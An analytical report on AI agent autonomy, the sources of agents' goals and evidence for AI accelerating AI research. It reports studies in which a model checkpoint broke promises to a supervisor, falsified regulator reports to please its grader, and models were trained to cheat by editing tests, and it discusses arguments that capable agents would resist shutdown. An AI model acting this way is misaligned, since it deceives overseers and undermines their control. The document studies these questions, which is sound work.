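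Anthropic also studied almost a million tool calls, such as running code or sending a message, by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for very simple ones (87%), probably because approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. These figures rely on Claude's classification of the calls, and Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone checked the work later.

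Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. One reason is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases. If ability were the only limit, their length would have jumped when a new model came out. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

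This makes an overhang plausible but doesn't show how large it is. The models and the product were improving over the same months, so the staff figures don't show what would have happened if people had simply intervened less. Anthropic also rightly warns against comparing its 45-minute turns directly with METR's much longer time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which doesn't measure running time.

### Approval that is only a formality

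If a user clicks "approve" without reading, the agent has more autonomy than its settings suggest. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends checking for this by recording how long users take to approve the agent's proposals and how often they edit or reject them.

These records can be hard to interpret. Auto-review approved 99% of the requests it received, and a human reviewer with the same record might be careless or might be supervising a very good agent. The same paper suggests a more direct test, where evaluators slip in wrong proposals and block them before they take effect. If a reviewer misses 18 out of 20, the approval step is a weak check on the agent.

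People's attention also varies. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that how closely they watched an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had. An agent with the same settings may therefore have more real autonomy late in the workday, when its user is tired.

In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers before and after AI agents began contributing to their projects. Their reviews of proposed code became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened among 228 developers on projects without agents, so the agents were probably not the cause. The cause hardly matters for rating autonomy, though, because agents have more freedom if reviewers let more through.

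### Whether AGI has to be autonomous

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI has all three at or above the level of the most capable people. Aguirre prefers this to "human-level AI" because people differ enormously and AI is already far ahead of them at some tasks and behind at others.

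Aguirre includes autonomy because he thinks people are so effective because they combine all three properties, and that AI with the same combination could replace them outright. His policy proposals also depend on the combination. He wants developers to face strict liability for harm caused by systems with all three properties, and lighter rules for "Tool AI", which can be very capable but lacks at least one of them or has guaranteed controls.

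Morris and colleagues leave autonomy out of their definition of AGI. They argue that greater capability "unlocks" new ways of working with AI but doesn't determine which one people choose. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, a learner may need to drive one manually to prepare for a licence test. Similarly, people might build an AGI but let it act alone only for some jobs, or not at all.

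Part of this disagreement comes from using the word "autonomy" in two senses. Aguirre means a full AGI's ability to work without help or oversight, while Morris and colleagues mean how much the owner allows the system to do on its own. They would probably accept much of what Aguirre has in mind, since they already expect an AGI to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help.

It seems better to leave permission out of a definition meant to describe a system. Otherwise a change in the law could turn a system into AGI, as it could under OpenAI's charter. The case for including permission is stronger when judging danger, because a system allowed to act unsupervised can do more harm before anybody notices. But Feng and colleagues give a good counterexample even here. If one agent can earn money alone and another can do so once its user clicks "approve", the second is hardly any safer, and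 a law that treated them very differently would mostly encourage developers to add an approval button.

### Whether a tool could match an agent

Required approvals can keep a system's autonomy low even when it is very capable. It is less clear whether an AI could be extremely capable at nearly everything without being an agent, and whether people would be content to keep it that way. Here, an agent pursues goals through a series of actions, while a tool answers a question or does a limited job and stops. Tools can still run unsupervised. Feng and colleagues give the example of a program that can only use a calculator but runs calculations in the background all day.

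Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that general capability could come from a large collection of AI services. His main example is a translation system, which could know a great deal about the world without aiming to change it. Knowing history, psychology and chemistry would help it translate, but its task would still be to take in one text and produce another. If developers train it for quality and efficiency, it should spend its computation on the translation, not on plans for changing the world.

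No single service would be general, but one of them would develop new ones. If a hospital needed software to plan its operating theatres, that service could ask the hospital what it needed, then build a program, test it and later improve it. Together the services could eventually do any task people wanted. Drexler concludes that there would be little reason to build an AGI agent that keeps transforming itself, since the services could already provide whatever it offered.

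Drexler thinks competition could force people to hand over control of tactical decisions in markets and battles, where a fraction of a second may matter. Strategic decisions are different because the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can assess the AI's advice before they act. He expects some services to be agents with limited tasks, and he accepts that the same technology could make dangerous agents easier to build.

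*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) instead proposes a single system, called "Scientist AI", that would try to understand the world but not act in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities to show its uncertainty. People could use the system for research, or as a guardrail by having it estimate the chance that another AI's planned action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high.

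The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued against earlier proposals of this kind in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He says a tool has to wait for a person to read its answer and act on it, so a competitor using an agent will be faster and cheaper. He also argues that agents will be more intelligent, even if people only want answers from them. An agent can choose which data to examine, which line of reasoning to continue and which experiment to run, while a pure tool can only work with what it is given.

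Debugging supports this second argument. When a program crashes, a tool might read the code and guess at the fault, while an agent could run the program, test a suspicion, and run it again to find the fault. Drexler could reply that running a few tests is itself a limited service with a clear end, which seems right. Gwern's argument shows that a good tool needs to take some actions, but not that it needs open-ended goals or freedom from approval.

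The evidence so far is mixed. Advanced mathematics seems to support Drexler, because a proof is a limited product that people or software can check, and GPT-6 Astra scores nearly perfectly on very hard problems. But such models solve them through long reasoning in which they choose what to try next, which is the kind of internal action Gwern had in mind.

Codex supports the economic argument more clearly. Trębacz and colleagues report that requests for approval frustrated users and often made long background sessions impossible, and that some people switched to Full Access to avoid them. OpenAI responded by having another AI handle most approvals, and by April 2026 most use of the Codex desktop app inside the company was in this setting. These users gave up control over individual commands but still chose the projects, as Drexler would expect.

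Experiments could provide better evidence by testing two versions of the same model with equal computing budgets. One would answer scientific questions from a fixed set of data, and the other could choose its own experiments. If the second version's lead grew as models improved, that would support Gwern's argument, while a shrinking lead would support the case for Scientist AI. Researchers could also compare a single agent with a set of limited services on a project lasting several months. The best test of the economic argument would be to compare companies that let AI choose their products and budgets with competitors that use AI only to advise managers.

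Even if tools performed as well as agents, a programmer could turn a brilliant question-answering system into an agent, perhaps a very capable one, by writing a short loop that asks it what to do next, carries out the answer and asks again. Aguirre therefore wants legal limits and doesn't rely on the market to favour tools. A Scientist AI used as a guardrail would be needed only if other people were running agents.

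## Finding out where a system's goals come from

A programmer who runs a model in a loop, repeatedly asking it what to do next, normally also gives it an aim. If the resulting agent does something nobody asked for, it may have found a useful step towards that aim, it may have misread a vague request, or it may be following an aim it picked up in training. People tend to describe all three as an AI "having its own goals", but they have different causes and remedies.

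### Six sources, from assignment to revision

Goals can come from at least six sources. They are listed here roughly in order of how much people decide.

1. **An assigned task.** A traveller asks an agent for the cheapest flight to Lisbon on 3 May, and it looks for that flight.
2. **A subgoal worked out on the way.** In one simulated test from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a locked door blocks the path to the goal, so the agent has to fetch a key first. It did so every time, but its final aim was still the one in the prompt.
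3. **A vague instruction filled in.** A manager tells an agent to "sort out the complaints", and the agent has to decide whether that means filing them, answering them or finding their cause.
4. **New tasks proposed under a given aim.** Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, describe "autotelic" agents, which generate their own goals and learning signals. For example, an engineer might program a robot arm to practise whatever it is currently getting better at. It might push a cube around until its progress slows, then start stacking cubes. Nobody chose stacking, but the engineer chose the aim of making progress.
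5. **An unintended aim from training.** Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give the example of a game-playing agent whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin. It learned to run to the right instead.
6. **A final aim that the system revises.** Examples are easier to find among people, such as a lawyer who took up law for the money but came to care more about her clients. The AI equivalent would be an agent that was told to maximise a shop's profits and, without any retraining, gave up profit as an aim and adopted another.

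A system clearly sets its own final aim only in the last case. An autotelic agent generates goals, but they serve an aim that somebody built in. Nobody intended the coin agent's aim, but the agent didn't choose it either.

The same action can have different sources. When researchers removed the door from the key-and-door test, the key became useless but still influenced the agent's behaviour. They suspect the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games. It could therefore pick up a key in one room as a step towards opening a door, and in another only because of that association.

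### Why complexity is a separate question

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* rates agents by "goal complexity", on a scale from GC.0 to GC.5.

| Level | What the agent can do | Systems placed there |
|---|---|---|
| GC.0 | Pursue no goal, so it isn't an agent | None |
| GC.1 | Pursue a single goal fairly directly | None |
| GC.2 | Pursue a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions | AlphaGo |
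| GC.3 | Break a complex goal into subgoals and pursue them fairly directly | ChatGPT-3.5 |
| GC.4 | Balance and sequence many subgoals, some of them hard | Claude 3.5 with tools, Waymo's self-driving car |
| GC.5 | Do all of this, generate its own goals without limit and interpret vague objectives | None |

Up to GC.4, the scale measures how complicated a goal an agent can handle. GC.5 also requires the ability to generate goals, but an agent can have one ability without the other. An agent might run a ten-year programme of drug trials, with hundreds of competing subgoals, entirely on a company's orders. It would stay at GC.4 however complicated the programme became. A toy program could invent a trivial new goal every morning, such as sorting files by the third letter of their names, and still rate no higher than GC.1.

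Kasirzadeh and Gabriel may have combined the two abilities because they think more capable agents "can form or pursue more complex goals". The definition of goal-directed behaviour in *Defining AI Agents* also covers both forming objectives and achieving them.

It seems better to stop the scale at GC.4 and record the source of the goal separately. GC.5 also includes interpreting vague objectives, which ordinary chatbots have to do every day. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest approximating goal complexity by the length of the tasks an agent can do, measured against human effort, so a time horizon already provides much of the information that the lower levels would.

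### Changing the instruction, then the beliefs

The simplest way to find a goal's source is to change the instruction and keep everything else the same. If the traveller asks for Porto instead and the agent books Porto, the destination came from the request. If it still books Lisbon, the cause must be something else, such as an old note in its memory or a habit from training.

Watching a system follow its instructions doesn't reveal an aim that happens to agree with them. For example, if the coin in a game is always at the right-hand end of the level, an agent that seeks coins and one that runs to the right will do the same thing. They will behave differently only if the coin is moved.

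Language models raise the same problem, but the task is usually to tell whose preferences a model is following. During training, an automated grader scores a model's answers. A model that does what users want and one that does what the grader rewards will behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what models believed about users and about the grader.

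They first generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles, style guides and transcripts of company meetings. In one set, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer a longer method called a for-loop. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each set and compared how often the copies used comprehensions:

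gap = *R*(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − *R*(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

Here *R* is the share of programs that use comprehensions. If it is 90% for one copy and 30% for the other, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would be in users' favour. For most comparisons, the researchers converted each rate *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), before subtracting, because a rate already close to 0 or 100% can move only slightly further in that direction.

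The grader and the users have to prefer different things. If the documents said only that the grader rewards comprehensions, a model might infer that users like them too and write them for the users' sake. The documents also never describe how AI models behave, so the model can't imitate behaviour it has read about there. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but a model can recognise that as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

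To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, it showed the version trained to please users slightly favouring the grader. The researchers attribute this to how they trained that version, partly because the original model already favoured graders.

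### A promise that depends on the grader

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little.

A further experiment tested a conflict between honesty and finishing the job. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. One set of documents described the grader as rewarding finishing and OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty, and the other set described the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

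| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents as when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. It mostly stopped when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though those documents also said that OpenAI's leadership cared more about finishing the task. The results were similar in a test where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

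Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version that had learned to cheat by editing the tests. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

This is good evidence that training can produce an aim developers didn't intend, but it comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The checkpoints also lacked safety training, so the 87% may not hold for the o3 that OpenAI released. A weak result on another model would be hard to interpret, because the method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked and models don't always recall the planted beliefs during a task.

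The test also can't show whether pleasing the grader is a final aim. A model might do it for its own sake, or to avoid being modified in a way that would interfere with some other aim. Højmark and colleagues point out that the model's behavior looks the same in both cases while someone is supervising it.

The test also shows only what the behaviour follows now, not where the aim came from. Højmark and colleagues could link the model's tendency to favour the grader to training because they had checkpoints from different stages. Someone with only the finished model couldn't do this. If that model ignored everyone's preferences, it might have an unintended aim from training or one it had adopted later, and they would need a record of its earlier behaviour to tell which. The test's result may also vary with the setting, since a model could follow graders when it writes code and users when it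 chats.

### What agents do without a task

If models have aims of their own, these should be easiest to see when nobody gives them a task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each, telling them they had no task and could do what they wanted. The models stayed active in all 18 runs. GPT-5 and o3 took on projects in all six of their runs, including a new algorithm based on how ants leave trails. Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy about its own nature in all three of its runs. In other runs, models experimented on themselves, for example by predicting their own next action.

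In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 for 30 hours on a simulated island with some blocks, a rock and a ring. The agents climbed hills, bowled with the rock and drew pictures with the blocks. Six also found that a block thrown in mid-jump goes much higher, which the island's designers hadn't known.

The agents' instructions weaken these results as evidence of self-set goals. Szeider's prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and said that it must choose what to explore. The main island runs included a file describing the agent as curious, easily bored and interested in learning. In both studies, the software also called the model again whenever it stopped. One island agent that had decided to rest answered each automatic "continue" with a full stop. The agents did choose the bowling and the ants,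 but people had given them the aim of exploring, so they are closest to autotelic agents.

Agents given less encouragement often do very little. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten mostly small or older models a folder of realistic public-service records, such as hospital staffing tables. With three open-ended prompts, including "Do what you want," the agents read the records in 97% of runs but produced a file or chose a task in only 19%. When the prompt asked for a short summary of the files, they produced something in 86% of runs, so most of the productive behaviour resulted from the instruction.

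The open-ended figure varied widely between models, from 0% for Gemma-3-12B to 90% for Apertus-8B. Even the 90% isn't much evidence of purpose, because most of the Apertus runs that wrote files wrote only boilerplate. In about a third of all open-ended runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction. It had no way to ask for one, so the study recorded some attempts to seek direction as inaction.

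A vague request didn't help most of these models. Among the nine that could be compared directly, 19% of runs produced something when the prompt was "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", compared with 17% under the open-ended prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was tested only in this part, worked on a pending problem in 87% of its runs. Newer models may therefore be much better at filling in vague instructions, which is useful but isn't the same as setting final aims. *OpenLife* (2026), a study of agents living in an open online world, also found that the agents mostly reacted to events at first and started little themselves. Its researchers attributed this partly to the agents' software, which they then changed.

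Even when a model chooses its own goal, the choice may not reflect a lasting aim. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models and 175 people choose which of six potions to learn to brew. People gradually learned the recipes and then practised them in rotation. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B favoured the easier potions more than people did, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude and a model called Centaur tended to pick whichever potion was listed first. If reordering the options changes which goal a system pursues, their order explains the choice better than a lasting aim does.

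### Whether intelligence brings its own aims

Current models' behaviour doesn't settle what much more capable systems would do. Aguirre asserts that superhuman general AI would "by its very nature" have goals and agency beyond those of people. Two well-known arguments about intelligence and goals are relevant to this claim, but neither quite supports it.

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. For example, a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and that skill doesn't determine which ends a system pursues.

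One objection is that a truly intelligent being would realise that counting sand is pointless. On Bostrom's account, it could know that people think so, and even understand why, without caring. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon extend the objection in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), arguing that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their view, a system that can outwit humanity at everything needs general intelligence, which should include the ability to reflect on goals, while the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for skill at finding ways to achieve goals. A defender of the thesis can reply that a system could reflect on its goals and still judge them by the values it already has.

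The reply seems enough to defend the thesis, but only because the thesis is so narrow. It covers which combinations are possible, not which ones training will produce. Language models learn from human writing, and developers then train them to follow instructions, so their aims are unlikely to be a random draw from all possible aims. The thesis also doesn't show that a capable system must have final goals. It does imply that nobody should count on greater intelligence to correct a bad aim.

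The instrumental convergence argument is about subgoals. Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), imagined a robot built only to play chess. If somebody switches it off, it can't win any more games, so a sufficiently capable robot would have a reason to resist. Bostrom argued more generally that an agent is usually more likely to achieve its final goals, whatever they are, if it survives, keeps those goals, improves its thinking and technology, and acquires resources.

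If this is right, capability could lead an agent to resist being switched off even though nobody asked it to. Resisting would be a subgoal, like fetching the key, though people would probably say the agent had developed a will of its own. By the same argument, more capable agents may even be less likely to revise their final aims. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books. If it came to enjoy burning them, its future self would destroy what it now wants to protect, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

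The argument's main difficulty is with limited tasks. An agent that has to book one flight gains almost nothing from surviving until next year. Bostrom replied in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that even an agent with a finite target, such as making a million paperclips, might never stop checking whether it had reached that target. But this assumes the agent will use any amount of resources for a tiny gain in certainty, and developers can train agents to stop when a job is good enough.

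In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine how far the convergence goes. He found that agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to preserve those desires, leave less to chance and keep their options open. He found no similar tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources.

None of Szeider's agents asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session. This is only weak evidence against instrumental convergence, because the runs were short, the agents had few tools, and most of them may have had no lasting goal that survival would help them achieve.

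### What would make a goal the system's own

Philosophers disagree about what would make any of these aims the system's own. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other animals in having desires about their desires. An addict may crave a drug and also want not to act on the craving, which makes the craving less fully the addict's own. On this view, an AI's aim would be its own only if the system in some sense endorsed it.

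One island agent did something that looks a little like this. It had celebrated juggling a block for 50 cycles, then checked its records and found that the cycles were too quick to have been real catches. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. The reflection changed what the agent did as well as what it said. But the agent only revised the standard for a game and didn't ask whether it should care about games.

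Daniel Dennett required less before saying that a system has desires. His "intentional stance" means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett thought that if this works reliably, and better than simpler explanations, there is no further fact about whether the desires are real. One of his examples was a programmer's remark that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". No line of the program stated such a rule, but the description helped people predict its moves. Critics object that thermostats would then have desires. Dennett largely accepted this, though treating a thermostat as an agent adds little to knowing how it works.

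Others hold that a trained system has no goals of its own. In one version of this view, its goals belong to the people who built it, as a thermostat's purpose belongs to its owner. Dennett replied that natural selection built people to spread their genes, and that people's goals are still their own even though they came from somewhere else.

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds treat a chatbot as playing a character. They suggest that when it talks about wanting to survive, the wish belongs to the character and not to the model. This fits some alarming self-reports well. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) asked models that had become broadly misaligned what goal they would pursue if nobody controlled them, and the answers included "World Domination".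 The question prompts a villain's answer, so a model could give one without having any lasting plan. But Shanahan and colleagues warn that a character's actions can do real harm if the chatbot has access to tools.

These views lead to different descriptions of the late o3 checkpoint. Dennett could say that it wanted to please its grader, because that description predicts when it will break a promise. Frankfurt would ask whether it endorsed that want. On the role-play view, the want belongs to a character the model is playing. All of these views are compatible with the 87% and 9% figures, which matter more to anyone relying on the model's promise than what we call its aim.

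## Judging whether AI is improving itself

A model that never sets its own goals can still write the code that trains its successor, so tests for goal-setting can't show whether AI is improving AI. People use "self-improving" for at least five situations, and good evidence for one may be weak evidence for the others.

### Five situations with one name

1. A system adapts within one task. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to get substantially better at a board game over ten plays. The practice improved their play, but it didn't help anyone build a better model.
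2. AI tools help human researchers. An engineer might ask a model to find a bug in some training code and then carry on with the work. Such help can be an illusion. In a trial by METR (2025), software developers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, although they felt faster. Newer tools do seem to speed developers up.
3. AI runs whole research projects. A person supplies a question, and an agent designs the experiments, runs them and writes up the results.
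4. AI chooses the research. It decides which questions deserve money and when to give up on an idea. Anthropic has tested a small part of this by comparing Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choices held up 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But choosing the next step is much easier than choosing the project.
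5. AI development becomes a closed loop. One model helps to build a better model, which helps to build the next one sooner than the first could have, and so on.

The term "recursive self-improvement" fits the closed loop best. Roman Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) distinguishes three kinds of program. A self-modifying program changes its own code, as some computer viruses do to avoid detection, but doesn't necessarily get better. A self-improving program gets better within a fixed design, so its gains eventually run out. A recursively self-improving program can replace its design repeatedly, and each version is better than the last at producing the next.

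The Darwin Gödel Machine is a borderline case of recursive self-improvement. Its coding agents rewrite their own code, and it keeps agents according to their scores on programming tests. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that some parts of the search process never change. The agents also don't retrain the language model they run on. The machine is therefore self-improving in Yampolskiy's sense, but probably not recursively self-improving.

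Writers in 2026 often use the term more loosely. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* defines it as "the automation of AI research using AI agents", which could cover an agent that runs whole projects. Anthropic uses it for AI that develops the next generation of AI entirely by itself. Neither definition requires progress to speed up.

Suppose one laboratory has no human staff, and its AI produces a slightly better model every six months, year after year. Its research is fully automated but is not accelerating. At a second laboratory, people approve every experiment, but successive improvements of equal size take twelve months, then nine, then six. This laboratory has a recursive loop if the better models shortened the wait. METR (2026) made a similar point in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, which had not accounted for the possibility that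 AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

### Why the unautomated part matters so much

A laboratory can automate most of its work and still not move much faster. The reason is a rule that the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 about running programs on several processors. If a share *s* of the work goes *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

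speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If a research project takes 100 days and AI makes 90 of those days' work ten times faster, that part takes nine days. The other ten days don't change, so the project takes 19 days and is 5.3 times faster overall. If AI instead does 26% of the work instantly, 74 days remain and the project is only 1.35 times faster.

| Share of the work affected | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Takes no time |
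|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.2 | 100 |

Even if AI helps with 99% of the work, the project goes less than twice as fast if that help only halves the time the work takes. In AI research, the part that doesn't speed up might include waiting for a training run to finish or persuading a manager to pay for it.

The share must be the fraction of time the work took before AI sped it up. In the first example, the accelerated work used to take 90 days out of 100 but now takes nine out of 19. A researcher who used only timesheets from after the change would put the share at 47%, and the formula would give a speed-up of 1.7 instead of 5.3.

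Amdahl's rule also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but in practice they do more of whatever has become faster. When code takes minutes to write, a researcher may build five versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to build. This could make the research more productive than the rule predicts, or it could just increase the amount of code.

### More code and a larger share of the work

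In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR (2026) points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Cobb-Douglas, a standard economic model, estimates the increase in research output by raising the increase in code to the power of the share of time researchers used to spend coding. If they spent half their time coding, their output would be 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as high. All the models METR tried gave a figure above two.

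These results assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and that code is no wordier. Neither is certain when an AI writes the code, since there is little pressure to keep its code brief. Under Amdahl's rule, doing half the job eight times faster would speed up the whole job by a factor of only 1.8. The Cobb-Douglas result is higher, at 2.8, because in that model extra code can make up for a shortage of other things, such as careful planning.

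A second measure is the share of the work that AI does. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the estimate, the company produced it in three steps:

1. It drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from the work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026.
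2. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 groups, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

The ratings use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone). At AL4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. This is roughly what "led" means. Claude did not reach AL5 on any of the work, but more than 90% of it was at the level of collaboration or above.

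The rise since February is too large to dismiss as noise. But Claude rated its own role in the tasks, and if it was slightly too generous about what counts as "leading", it could have moved many tasks from collaboration to AL4. People could check this by rating a random sample of the tasks themselves. The 26% also can't be used directly in Amdahl's formula, which requires a share of the time the work used to take. If the tasks Claude leads were always quick, taking them over would save less time than the percentage suggests.

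If the percentages did match shares of the old working time, the collaborative work would matter more than the 26% led by AI. Suppose the AI-led work took no time, the collaborative 64% went only 1.6 times as fast, and the remaining 10% took as long as before. The whole would then go twice as fast. Headlines about the 26% may therefore leave out the larger part of the effect.

### How fast the models are getting better

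To judge whether the loop is closed, we need to know whether better models are arriving faster, which neither code nor shares of work can show. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

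METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the public calculation, which uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

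| Calculation | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier figures were too low, part of the acceleration would be an artefact.

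Another weakness of the index is that dividing one rate by another cancels out the size of a point only if a point means the same at the top of the scale as lower down. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes that condition harder to check.

Leaving out unreleased models can also change the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with progress otherwise as fast as before. Including internal models makes a lasting acceleration look much more likely. A single jump would be weaker evidence of a self-improvement loop, because it might come from one good idea.

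METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is now responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The 80% is a share of the increase in the rate of progress, not a share of the research. On a simple reading, if Anthropic's rate of progress has gone from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI, the rate would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

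Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check it. METR took no payment, and it disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The assessment is much better evidence than a company's account of itself, but readers have to trust METR's judgment about the redacted evidence.

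The result matters partly because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from a leading indicator in the private version, according to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

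METR's confidence interval is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a plain yes or no hides that. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's report and the wording of the policy that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

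### Why twice the progress may need ten times the labour

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, argues that researchers must have become far more than twice as fast.

Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, any speedup in progress has to come from better methods. Suppose compute used to provide between a third and a half of progress. For the overall rate of progress to double, methods would then have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before.

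Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so extra labour alone gives diminishing returns. Cotra again uses a Cobb-Douglas model and assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally. With the same compute for experiments, tripling the rate of discovery would take nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, she puts the labour multiple at roughly four to nine.

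Finally, faster discovery uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. This brings Cotra's estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about twelve times as productive.

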